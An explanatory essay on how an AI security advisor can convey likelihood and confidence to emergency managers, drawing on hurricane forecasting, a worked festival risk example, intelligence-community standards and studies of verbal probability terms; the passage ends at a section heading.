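# How an AI advisor should convey its uncertainty when recommending security decisions

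## What an AI security advisor tells its users, and how its advice can fail

An AI security advisor is a computer system that estimates how likely a danger is, or recommends what to do about it, for a person who makes the decision, such as a county emergency manager, a stadium security officer or a military planner. The advisor doesn't carry out its own recommendations, so its effect depends on what the decision-maker believes after reading them. An accurate estimate is useless if the decision-maker dismisses it, and a poor one does more damage the more they trust it. Much of the difficulty is therefore in how the system expresses doubt and which dangers it mentions.

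### Who the decision-makers are

The best-documented users are emergency managers in the United States, a different group from the firefighters and paramedics who carry out rescues. In *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026), a podcast from the US research organisation RAND, Jessica Jensen says they work behind the scenes to prepare organisations for disasters and work out how to divide resources when time is short and information is uncertain. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports that more than half of local agencies have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff.

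Greenberg and Anderson wrote for Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, after workshops and interviews with 49 participants from 37 organisations. Such a sample is informative about what the work is like, but cannot show how common a practice is. The burden managers named most often was situational awareness, the job of assembling a usable picture of events from many separate feeds. One rural manager described filtering "a lot of white noise" to find what local partners needed to know. Participants feared they would misjudge a key indicator amid the noise and then fail to act, or take the wrong action.

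### What AI already does for them

Participants most often cited using large language models (LLMs), AI systems that answer in ordinary language. Managers use them for research, note-taking, translation, exercise scenarios and incident action plans. One official, the only emergency manager in his jurisdiction, has an LLM do research at night for plans that he works on by day. Some offices have approved a particular model. In others, staff use personal accounts, and their superiors worry that less experienced colleagues will miss an error and base a recommendation on it. An LLM used for drafting can easily be used for advice as well. One expert at the workshops suggested giving an LLM the emergency plan and the latest situation report, then asking it for the day's critical tasks.

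How far this has spread is uncertain. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) relies on a national survey that Argonne National Laboratory published in 2025. In that survey, AI was the least accessible of eight technologies, and 39% of offices serving fewer than 50,000 people could not get access to it. The survey is old by the standards of the field, and Jensen says in the podcast that managers have since been experimenting with whatever their organisations allow.

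Jensen and colleagues counted 1,179 AI-enabled products from 717 companies that could support emergency management, but they did not observe which of these any office uses or how well they perform. More than 40% are general-purpose products not designed for the field. Fewer than 1% come with even a vendor's claim to meet either of the two main AI governance standards, so a manager will seldom find outside assurance about a product. Jensen and colleagues still consider it an open research question whether LLMs can support emergency management tasks effectively.

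Other uses are still proposed or in development. Greenberg and Anderson's participants named 40 promising applications, with predictive analytics for decision support at the top, and one city is building dispatch software that would send out alerts after a human approves them. *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), from the Markle Foundation, the charity that funded both studies, lists pilot projects among its next steps and overreliance among practitioners' concerns. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), produced for the US Department of Homeland Security, profiles technologies that could give every local and state government a shared live picture of an emergency. It drew on three exercises in which practitioners brainstormed future tools. A manager who asks a chatbot today to rank the threats to a public event has already gone further than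 any of these proposals.

### A deployed case: hurricane forecasting

The strongest example of an AI system in daily use for decisions about danger comes from the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. The centre first used AI-based models in real-time operations in the 2025 season, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). One of them, from Google DeepMind, was on trial that season. In 2026 the centre added it to some of its consensus aids, which blend several models, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

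Cangialosi and colleagues report that in the 2025 Atlantic season, DeepMind's model had an average error of 41.4 nautical miles when predicting a storm's position 48 hours ahead, against 49.2 for the official forecast. At five days the official forecast was slightly better, with an error of 168.5 nautical miles against 173.1. Their wind speed errors were within 1.5 knots of each other at every range. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett urges people to follow the official forecast because it surpasses any individual model, but the National Hurricane Center's own track figures for 2025 don't fully support that claim. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that by early September 2026, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones.

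Human specialists still write the forecast, partly because individual models can swing sharply from one run to the next. Lowry explains that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that jumps every six hours. A model can also be good at one thing and mediocre at another. When Hurricane Isaias approached in October 2026, conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. But the centre's blended forecast did better on the storm's strength (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

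Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes increasing the number of possible futures the model produces for each storm from 50 to 1,000, to capture rare but consequential outcomes such as sudden strengthening. If an outcome has a 1% chance and the futures are drawn independently, a set of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50), whereas a set of 1,000 should include it about ten times.

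The hurricane case makes AI advice look better than it generally is. The NHC scores its forecasts after each season against where the storms went, and a specialist reviews the model's output before it reaches the public. A one-person county office using a personal chatbot account has no such record of the chatbot's accuracy and no specialist to review its advice.

### Likelihood and calibration

A likelihood is the probability that an event happens in a stated place and period, such as "a 1% chance that water reaches the campsite between Friday and Sunday." "Flooding is possible" does not state a likelihood, because no outcome could count against it.

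Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a port's well-calibrated screening system gives each of 200 containers a 10% chance of holding contraband, inspectors should find contraband in about 20 of them.

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes a check of this kind on its human forecasters. They assign each patch of disturbed weather a chance of becoming a tropical cyclone, in steps of ten percentage points, and they made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated, but that the seven-day forecasts were too low when they gave probabilities from 10% to 30%. This error matters because readers are most inclined to disregard a threat when its stated probability is low.

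### The festival example

In an example with invented figures, a county is preparing for a three-day outdoor festival with a low-lying campsite. Its AI advisor gives the emergency manager the probability of each of five threats and the loss to expect if the threat occurs and the county has taken no precautions. The losses include deaths and injuries, converted into money. Multiplying probability by loss gives the expected loss, the average the county would lose per festival if it could run the same event many times.

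| Threat | Probability | Loss if unprotected | Expected loss | Rank by probability | Rank by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat illness | 50% | $0.5m | $0.25m | 1 | 4 |
| Severe storm | 30% | $2m | $0.6m | 2 | 3 |
| Crowd crush | 4% | $20m | $0.8m | 3 | 1 |
| Flash flood at the campsite | 1% | $70m | $0.7m | 4 | 2 |
| Vehicle attack | 0.2% | $100m | $0.2m | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | | $2.55m | | |

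Between the two rankings, heat illness falls from first place to fourth, and the flood rises from fourth to second. If the advisor listed only the two most probable threats, it would cover $0.85m of the expected loss, a third of the total. The omission would also be hard to notice afterwards. If the threats are independent, there is about a 95% chance that a given festival passes without a crush, a flood or an attack, which would make the short list look adequate.

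No county will ever hold enough festivals to check, against its own history, an estimate that each has a 0.2% chance of a vehicle attack. If that estimate is right, 500 festivals would bring one attack on average, with a 37% chance of none.

### When an unlikely threat justifies action

A ranking does not tell the manager what to do, because precautions have a price. Meteorologists use a simple test for this, the cost-loss rule. Let p be the probability of the threat, C the cost of protection, and L the loss that the protection would prevent. If the county does nothing, it bears an expected loss of p × L. If it protects itself, it pays C whatever happens and avoids that loss. Protection is the cheaper course on average when p × L is greater than C, and dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

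protect when p > C / L

Moving the campsite to higher ground costs $0.35m and, if it works fully, prevents a loss of $70m in a flood. The move is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 0.35 / 70, or 0.5%. The advisor estimates a 1% chance, so the county should move the campsite even though a flood is unlikely. On average, the move leaves the county $0.35m better off.

By the same arithmetic, the county should pay no more to remove a threat completely than the expected loss from that threat, which is $0.25m for heat illness and $0.2m for a vehicle attack. The two sums are close even though heat illness is 250 times as likely.

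The result depends on how accurate the inputs are. If moving to higher ground prevented only half of the flood loss, L would be $35m and the threshold 1%, so moving and staying would be about equally good. If the true probability were 0.4%, the campsite should stay where it is. The rule also treats every dollar of loss as equally important, but a county that could not survive a $70m loss has reason to act even when the probability is below the threshold.

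### How the advice can go wrong

A user makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice. For example, the advisor misreads the site plan and recommends closing a gate that is the main way out, and the manager closes it.

An omission error is failing to act on a danger because the system did not raise it. For example, the advisor warns of heat and storms but not flooding, so the manager orders water and shelters but leaves the tents on the low ground. These two errors match the two fears that Greenberg and Anderson heard from practitioners. With the festival's figures, moving the campsite unnecessarily wastes $0.35m, while leaving it in the path of a flood costs $70m.

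Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, and it can produce either error. An example is a manager who stops reading the river bulletins because the advisor has been right all summer. A system's good record on one task can also mislead people about how well it does another. Lowry describes a European AI weather model that showed great promise on storm tracks in 2025 but predicted storm strength worse than a simple estimate from past climate, because it vastly underestimated the winds. Anyone who trusted its wind forecasts because its track forecasts were good would have prepared for too weak a storm.

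Algorithm aversion is the opposite error: rejecting an automated system's advice when following it would have been better. A manager shows it by ignoring the advisor's flood estimate because she moved the campsite last year and saw no rain. This reaction is easy to fall into under the cost-loss rule, because a move justified by a 1% chance of flooding will look like wasted money 99 times in 100, even if the advice was sound.

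In the festival example, the advisor has to do three things. First, it has to state low confidence when an estimate rests on thin evidence. Analytic confidence refers to how well founded a likelihood is, not how high it is, so a 1% estimate based on four years of stream records deserves less weight than a 1% estimate based on eighty. Second, it has to avoid inviting more trust than its accuracy warrants, without expressing so much doubt that the manager stops listening. Third, it has to mention the flood even though three other threats are more likely, while leaving out enough remote possibilities that the manager doesn't start ignoring the list.

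## Stating how likely a threat is and how sure the advisor is

New evidence would move a 1% flood estimate much further if it rested on four years of stream records than if it rested on eighty. A standard rule for updating probabilities shows how much further. Suppose an estimate p carries the weight of n years of records. After one more festival weekend it becomes:

(n × p + 1) / (n + 1) if the campsite floods

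(n × p) / (n + 1) if it stays dry

A single flood would raise the estimate based on eighty years of data from 1% to 2.2%, and the one based on four years from 1% to 21%. A manager who hears only "1%" can't tell which estimate she has, or whether calling someone upstream might change her plans.

### The three parts of analytic confidence

Statements of analytic confidence are meant to supply that missing information, but the term is vague. In 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, point out that this could have meant the judgement was about 90% likely to be true, or that the chance was nearer 60% and most analysts thought the judgement was probably correct. They propose splitting confidence into three parts that can vary separately.

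Reliability of the available evidence is how much an estimate comes from facts about the case rather than the analyst's prior assumptions. A doctor may think a patient is very unlikely to have a rare disease because few people have it. After many negative tests, the doctor might give much the same probability, but could now defend it with evidence about this patient.

The range of reasonable opinion is the spread of probabilities that informed people could defend. Good evidence does not always narrow it. Climate scientists run detailed simulations that leave little room for guesswork, yet teams using different models or data can reach substantially different results. Two flood models could likewise give substantially different probabilities of a flood at the campsite, even if each used eighty years of records.

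Responsiveness to new information is how far the estimate could shift if the analyst kept working on it. An estimate that could shift a lot deserves less confidence. Only information that the analyst could get in time, with the staff and money available, counts. A river gauge that a technician can repair by Thursday makes the flood estimate responsive, but a three-year survey of the valley would finish too late to count.

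Friedman and Zeckhauser use two presidential decisions to illustrate why responsiveness matters. In autumn 2010, Barack Obama asked intelligence officials to find other ways to learn who lived in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where they suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. By the following spring they had run out of feasible methods, and every week of delay gave the occupants more chance to leave, so Obama ordered a raid. In 2007, George W. Bush had to decide whether to strike a suspected Syrian reactor. Analysts were virtually certain of its military purpose, but it was years away from producing weapons-grade material and they could keep studying it, and Bush did not strike. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, recalls that Bush also thought a low-confidence finding of a weapons programme was too weak to justify a pre-emptive attack.

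The festival manager can't choose a response from the label "low confidence" alone, because the right response depends on the reason for the doubt. If two forecasters disagree, she can ask them why. If a gauge is offline, she can send someone to look at the river. If the records are short, she can do nothing about that before Friday.

### Whether people can use the distinctions

Three abstract notions are of little use if busy officials can't tell them apart. Friedman and Zeckhauser ran two survey experiments in 2016 to test whether officials can. The first surveyed 223 national security professionals studying at the US National War College, mostly military officers, with about a third from civilian agencies.

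Each respondent read three proposals: a raid to free hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader, and limits on air travel after a reported plot. The researchers varied the details at random. In the raid proposal, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a particular compound at either 60% or 75%. The analysts had either little reliable evidence or a lot, their disagreement was either minimal or significant, and they believed that further investigation either could or would not substantially change their assessment. Respondents then rated four statements on a seven-point scale: that decision-makers should approve the proposal, that they should gather more information first, that acting would be ethically problematic, and that it would be hard to defend in public.

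The probability and all three parts of confidence each affected at least two of the four ratings. On the central question of whether to approve the action, all the effects were statistically significant except that of reliability, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Responsiveness affected the wish to gather more information twice as much as it affected any other rating.

Disagreement among analysts had the most effect on respondents' willingness to wait, though the researchers had predicted it would matter most to their ethical and political judgements. The table gives respondents' average agreement, out of 7, that decision-makers should gather more information first.

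| | Further study could change the assessment | Further study would not change it |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Disagreement raised support for waiting by 0.7 points when further study could not help, but made no detectable difference when it could. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this as a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but at the festival it could lead a manager to leave the tents at risk on low ground because two forecasters disagreed, even after her advisor had told her that nothing more would be known by Friday. An advisor that reports a disagreement should therefore also say whether waiting could settle it.

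In the second experiment, 1,000 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, took the analyst's role. Each answered ten questions from a list of twenty, such as how likely Hillary Clinton was to win the 2016 presidential election. After giving each probability, they rated on a five-point scale whether they could defend it with reliable information, whether reasonable people could give substantially different answers, and whether further study could change their answer.

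Respondents gave all three parts of confidence the same rating only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases the ratings were at least three points apart. Careless answering could also produce this scatter, so Friedman and Zeckhauser checked whether the ratings varied systematically by question, after controlling for the probability and the other two ratings. They found that 65% of the question effects were statistically significant. On Clinton's chances, for example, respondents said they had unusually good evidence and were unusually unlikely to change their minds, but also that reasonable people were unusually likely to disagree.

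The experiments show that people without special training can tell the three parts apart, both as readers and as forecasters, but they don't show that this improves anyone's decisions. The professionals responded to short written scenarios with no lives at stake, and nobody checked whether the online respondents' confidence was justified.

### What intelligence agencies require

US intelligence analysts have had formal rules for expressing uncertainty since 2007. The current rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The directive requires analysts to state how likely an event is, using words from a fixed scale, and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. They should also explain what causes the uncertainty, such as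 old information or gaps in knowledge, and how far the judgement depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should name the signs that would make them more or less certain.

The directive also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can interpret the combination differently. In the flood example, "Flooding is very unlikely, with low confidence" might lead one manager to think that a flood is even less likely than "very unlikely" suggests, and another to think that the advisor doubts its own estimate and that the risk is higher.

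Putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences has not ended the confusion between them. In a 2019 paper released by ODNI (2024), researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence staff, complained that the 2007 directive told analysts to state their confidence without defining the levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but disagreed about what each level required. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the possibility of deception. Many of these factors also affect the likelihood, so neither analysts nor their readers could easily say what the confidence rating added.

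Complaints from senior readers led to a 2013 order to separate the two statements in the most important products, and the 2015 directive extended the rule. The researchers found that agencies were still issuing new guidance in late 2018, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The 2015 directive lists things that confidence may rest on, including the quantity and quality of sources, but it doesn't say what separates high confidence from moderate. An AI advisor could follow the rule about sentences and still tell the manager nothing useful by attaching "moderate confidence" to all five festival threats.

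The university's researchers also doubted that every pairing of likelihood and confidence makes sense. They called it nonsensical to say that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgement. They are right about invasions, which are so rare that only strong evidence could make one almost certain. Expressing low confidence amounts to admitting that there is no such evidence. But an advisor can coherently give a low probability with low confidence, and for rare threats will often need to do so to be honest. For example, an advisor can put a vehicle attack at 0.2% because such attacks are rare everywhere, while knowing almost nothing about this festival. Friedman and Zeckhauser's doctor is in the same position before running any tests.

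British practice comes closer to what a decision-maker needs. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines analytic confidence as how sound and stable the basis for a likelihood is. Analysts choose high, moderate or low after reviewing the information, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the situation. Because one rating covers all of these, two "low" ratings can have quite different causes. But a supporting statement then gives the source of the remaining doubt, its effect and, where appropriate, how analysts could raise their confidence. The last of these is most likely to help the manager with the offline gauge.

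### The objection that one probability is enough

Some theorists would say that the manager needs only the 1%. Henry Kyburg argued in *Higher Order Probabilities*, a paper from the 1980s that went online in 2013, that ordinary probabilities can always replace probabilities about probabilities with no conceptual or computational loss. Judea Pearl went further in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013), a paper from the same period. He argued that the model that produces an estimate already includes information about the estimate's accuracy, so a separate layer of probabilities is unnecessary.

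*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) describes two urns that look identical. In one, 40% of the marbles are red, and in the other, 80%. Someone who picks an urn at random and wins a prize for drawing a red marble has a 60% chance of winning, the average of the two. Many people would rather bet on an urn they know to be 60% red, even though the chance of winning is the same.

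The flood estimate has the same structure. The upstream gauge is offline, and the advisor believes that a reading would put the risk at either 5% or 0.2%, with chances of one in six and five in six:

(1/6 × 5%) + (5/6 × 0.2%) = 1%

If the manager must decide tonight, she should use this average. Leaving the tents where they are costs the county $0.7m on average, and moving them costs $0.35m, so she should move them, however weak the evidence. Weak evidence doesn't justify treating the 1% risk as zero, since the true state of the river could make the risk five times as high. New evidence should change an estimate based on four years of data more than one based on eighty, but until it arrives both estimates support the same decision.

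Giving a range without an estimate can mislead. A manager who hears only "between 0.2% and 5%" might reasonably take the midpoint, 2.6%, which is more than twice the advisor's estimate. Obama had a similar problem before the Abbottabad raid. Advisers gave him chances from 30 or 40% up to 95% that bin Laden was there, and he complained of getting "not more certainty but more confusion". He settled on about fifty-fifty, but Friedman and Zeckhauser calculate that four of the reported figures, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, average 69% if weighted equally.

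Averaging works only if the forecasters have seen the same evidence. Suppose one raises the flood risk to 3% because the ground is saturated, and another raises it to 4% because a storm has changed course. If neither has seen the other's evidence, the combined risk is probably above 4%, rather than the average of 3.5%. An advisor that merges several sources has to combine the evidence behind them, which a manager who has only the final percentages cannot do.

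Some decisions that cannot wait may still require more than a probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe in their later article that many people think it wrong for public authorities to cause harm without concrete evidence. Moving tents harms nobody, so a poorly evidenced 1% is reason enough. But if the manager turned particular people away at the gate as suspected attackers, he or she would have to show what the suspicion was based on. Some formal theories of choice also give confidence a role of its own. *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* represents confidence with nested sets of probabilities. An advisor might be fairly sure that the flood risk lies between 0.5% and 2%, and surer still that it lies between 0.2% and 5%. A county that couldn't survive a flood might then choose a plan that holds up across the wider range. Anyone who accepts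 ordinary expected-cost reasoning will see this as extra caution about losses, which the manager could apply without a second measure of uncertainty.

### What it is worth to check first

A single number is not enough when the manager can wait before deciding, as Friedman and Zeckhauser themselves argue. They describe three reports that Obama might have received, each putting the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 70%. In the first, analysts had exhausted their sources, and a month later the estimate would be 60%, 70% or 80%. In the second, the estimate would most likely rise to 80%, but it might instead fall to 50% or zero. In the third, there was a 35% chance that new intelligence would confirm his presence within the month, a 15% chance that it would rule him out, and a 50% chance of no change. Waiting is least useful in the first case and most useful in the third, but a president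 who heard only "70%" would not have known which case he faced.

An advisor's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates it might give later, weighted by how likely each one is. An advisor would contradict itself if it gave a 1% flood risk but thought the two gauge readings equally likely, because the estimates following those readings would average 2.6%. Developers can use this rule to easily test an AI advisor's statements for consistency before any flood happens.

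For the festival, the value of a check follows from the cost-loss rule, under which moving the campsite pays when the flood risk is above 0.5%. Suppose a reading will arrive while there is still time to move:

| Gauge reading | Chance | Flood risk | Cost of moving | Expected loss from staying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 6 | 5% | $0.35m | $3.5m | Move |
| Low | 5 in 6 | 0.2% | $0.35m | $0.14m | Stay |

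The manager would move after a high reading and stay after a low one. Her expected cost, before paying for the check, is:

(1/6 × $0.35m) + (5/6 × $0.14m) = $0.175m

Acting now costs $0.35m, so the check is worth up to the difference, $0.175m. The whole saving comes from the case where the reading is low and the county can skip a move that isn't worth its cost. Sending a technician upstream costs a few thousand dollars, so the check is clearly worthwhile.

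The general formula is:

value of checking = min(C, p × L) − average of min(C, q × L)

C, L and p mean the same as in the cost-loss rule, and q is the probability after the check. "Min" means the smaller of the two amounts, since the manager will choose the cheaper option. The average is over the check's possible results.

Delay can reduce this value. If the technician has only an even chance of restoring the gauge in time, and the county can still move the tents at the deadline, the attempt is worth half as much, $87,500. If a rushed move costs more, waiting is still the better choice on average as long as the move costs less than $1.4m, four times the normal price. If the county can't move the tents once the reading arrives, the manager should move them now.

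A check has value only if some possible result would change what the manager does, so an uncertain estimate doesn't always justify one. Suppose the gauge could show a risk of either 0.6% or 3%, again with chances of five in six and one in six. The average is still 1% and the advisor is still unsure, but both results are above 0.5%, so the county would move the campsite either way.

Pearl's point still holds. To do the calculation, the advisor needs only ordinary probabilities for what the gauge will show and for a flood given each reading, not a second-order probability. But those probabilities are in the advisor's model, so the manager doesn't have them unless the advisor reports them.

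### What a low-confidence statement should contain

A useful statement gives the estimate, its range, the reason for doubt and the check that could change the decision. For the flood, it might read:

> The chance of flooding at the campsite between Friday and Sunday is about 1%. The evidence for this estimate is weak because the upstream gauge is offline and local records cover only four years. A river level reading would probably lower the estimate to 0.2%, but there is a one in six chance that it would raise it to 5%. Moving the tents is worthwhile at 5% but not at 0.2%. I recommend sending someone to read the river level by noon on Thursday, and moving the tents if no reading arrives by then.

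The range here refers to a particular check and comes with the chance of each result, so the manager won't mistake it for a vague hedge around the 1%. The deadline stops her from waiting for information that may never come. The last instruction assumes that the gauge failed for a reason unrelated to the water, such as a flat battery. If rising water could have knocked it out, the missing readings are a warning, and the advisor should raise its estimate before anyone drives upstream.

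When no check is feasible, the advisor should say so and give the same 1%. If the advisor says "Nothing we can learn before Friday is likely to change this," the manager knows to decide now, which "low confidence" alone would not convey.

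## Choosing words or numbers for a probability

The sample flood warning puts the likelihood at "about 1%". A US intelligence analyst with the same evidence would have to write "almost no chance" or "remote", the terms ODNI's Directive 203 sets for that level. Chatbots also mostly answer in words like these. In experiments, readers do poorly at working back from such words to a figure near 1%.

### The Directive 203 scale

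Analysts may use either of two sets of terms, which share the same numeric ranges:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

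On this scale, heat illness at the festival (50%) is a "roughly even chance" and a severe storm (30%) is "unlikely". The crowd crush (4%) and the flood (1%) both have "almost no chance", though the crush is four times as likely. The vehicle attack (0.2%) has no term because the scale stops at 1%.

Other organisations' scales do go that low. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, uses "exceptionally unlikely" for anything below 1%. NATO uses "highly unlikely" for anything below 10%, so the attack would get the same term as the crush and the flood.

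### How readers understand the words

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia, to read eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the authors meant. One group saw only the words. Another could click a link to the official scale, a third could hover over the word to see its numerical range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the word.

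The researchers scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official one by the full span of the two ranges combined. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges overlap by 10 points out of a combined span of 19, so the answer scores 53%.

Mandel and Irwin objected in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021) that this formula penalises precision. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% scores only 60%, even though that range is entirely inside the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin re-analysed the data using the share of the reader's range that falls inside the official one, which gives this reader 100%.

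| What readers saw | Overlap, original formula | Overlap, re-analysis | Best estimate inside official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Words with a link to the scale | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Words with a pop-up range | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

By either formula, brackets helped far more than a scale that readers had to look up. Only 47% of the readers given a link to the scale opened it, and those who did checked it for about two of the eight sentences. A glossary at the end of an AI advisor's report would probably not help much either.

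Readers did worst with "unlikely". When Wintle and colleagues asked what each term meant outside a sentence, people put "unlikely" at 22% on average, near the bottom of its official range of 20–45%. They put "almost no chance" higher than the official scale does. A manager will therefore tend to imagine too low a figure when told that a 30% storm is "unlikely", and too high a figure when told that a 1% flood has "almost no chance".

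Neither analysis covered numbers without words. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested them with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants saw NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. They then read an intelligence assessment of whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (or, in another version, die). It gave the probability as a word, as a word with its range, or as the range alone. Under the re-analysis formula, the overlap between participants' interpretations and NATO's ranges was 40% for words, 72% for words with numbers and 75% for numbers alone. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so adding words to the numbers had no measurable benefit.

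People who saw only words barely distinguished "likely" from "unlikely". The median answer for each word was close to 50%, although they had read the definitions moments earlier. About 23% of them answered exactly 50%, compared with 5.5% of those who saw both words and numbers and 2.6% of those who saw only numbers. The mention of "half" the civilians may have prompted some people to answer 50%, but the other groups read the same sentence and seldom gave that answer.

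Readers who have just seen "10–40%" can score well by repeating it, so these results show that they took in the figure, but not that they understood what it implied. The lowest range that anyone saw beside a word in a test sentence was 5–20%, well above the probabilities of the festival's rarest threats. It is reasonable to expect numbers to work better at 1% or 0.2% too, but this is an extrapolation.

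### Shading and line thickness

Because intelligence agencies have long resisted numerical probabilities, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) tested visual alternatives in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*. They gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a network chart and asked how likely each of 12 people was to belong to an insurgent group. The links in the chart were labelled with probability phrases, mostly from the British government's scale, or varied in darkness or thickness. Without being told how to read the lines, 81% of participants took darker ones to mean a higher probability, and 93% took thicker ones to mean the same.

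The researchers measured how closely the estimates followed the intended probabilities, with 1 as a perfect score. Words scored 0.80, darkness 0.77 and thickness 0.72, and only the gap between words and thickness was statistically significant. When an item appeared twice, participants repeated their first estimate 84% of the time for words, 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness. Shading did about as well as words on the main measure, but the study did not include a numeric version. Shading works poorly for rare threats because people can distinguish only a few levels, so a 1% link and a 0.2% link would both look white.

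The most worrying result for a security advisor involved the phrase "remote chance". The British scale puts it at about 2.5%, but the participants' median reading was 30%. That matched their reading of "unlikely" and was three times their reading of "highly unlikely", so they got the order of the scale wrong as well as the numbers. They were reading in a second language, and native speakers may do better. Still, an advisor that called the flood a "remote chance" could make it look thirty times as likely as it is.

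### How language models use the same words

An advisor built on an LLM reads probability words in bulletins and reports, and chooses them when it writes. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared how GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, the Chinese model ERNIE-4 and 123 surveyed people interpreted 17 such expressions. GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's on 12 of them and GPT-3.5's on 11. GPT-4 matched people on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but its median was 10 points away from theirs on "unlikely" and 15 points away on "likely". All four models are now several generations old.

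The same researchers gave GPT-4 sets of 20 measurements and had it pick a phrase for the chance that the next one would fall in a given range. It did better than random choice, but it often kept the same phrase as the ranges became more probable. An advisor that did the same might describe the flood risk identically before and after a gauge reading raised it from 1% to 5%.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) report in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* that newer models are closer to people in the numbers they attach to probability expressions. They asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number on each of 11 expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. As a group, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was at "possible",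 which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. Some people took this word to mean almost zero and others nearly 50%.

For the other expressions, the models' numbers were generally higher than people's. People's averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, so the models were roughly five points higher per word. Petridis and colleagues found what they call suggestive evidence that this gap is larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but the extra amount was only about two points and disappeared when the models had to explain their answers.

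Describing a probability in words can falsely reassure a manager. Suppose an advisor estimates a 25% chance that a barrier will fail and calls this "unlikely", and the manager takes the word to mean 20%. She now thinks the site is safer than the advisor does, even if the 25% estimate was perfectly calibrated. With much rarer threats, she is likely to overestimate the risk instead. If the advisor calls a flood with a 1% chance "unlikely", she may take that to mean something near 20%.

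Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and later asked the same model what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Four smaller models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3 8B, were off by 26 to 28 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time. A county that runs a small model on its own computers to keep its plans private should expect larger errors. Even the smallest average error is more than four times the flood's probability, although the test covered the full scale from 0 to 100 and errors near the bottom may be smaller. The models could answer only in whole numbers, so the test doesn't show how they would describe 0.2%.

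Developers could instead use a model's record to work out what probability each of its phrases stands for. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had models answer quiz questions using expressions of uncertainty, then fitted a number to each expression to best predict which answers were right. In the simplest case, if 80 of 100 answers marked "possible" are correct, "possible" gets 80%. The method pulls rarely used phrases towards the values of similar ones because they have too few cases to fit on their own. The fitted numbers help a developer who wants to know when to trust the model, but they don't help the manager, who never sees them and reads "possible" with her own meaning in mind.

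### The case for words

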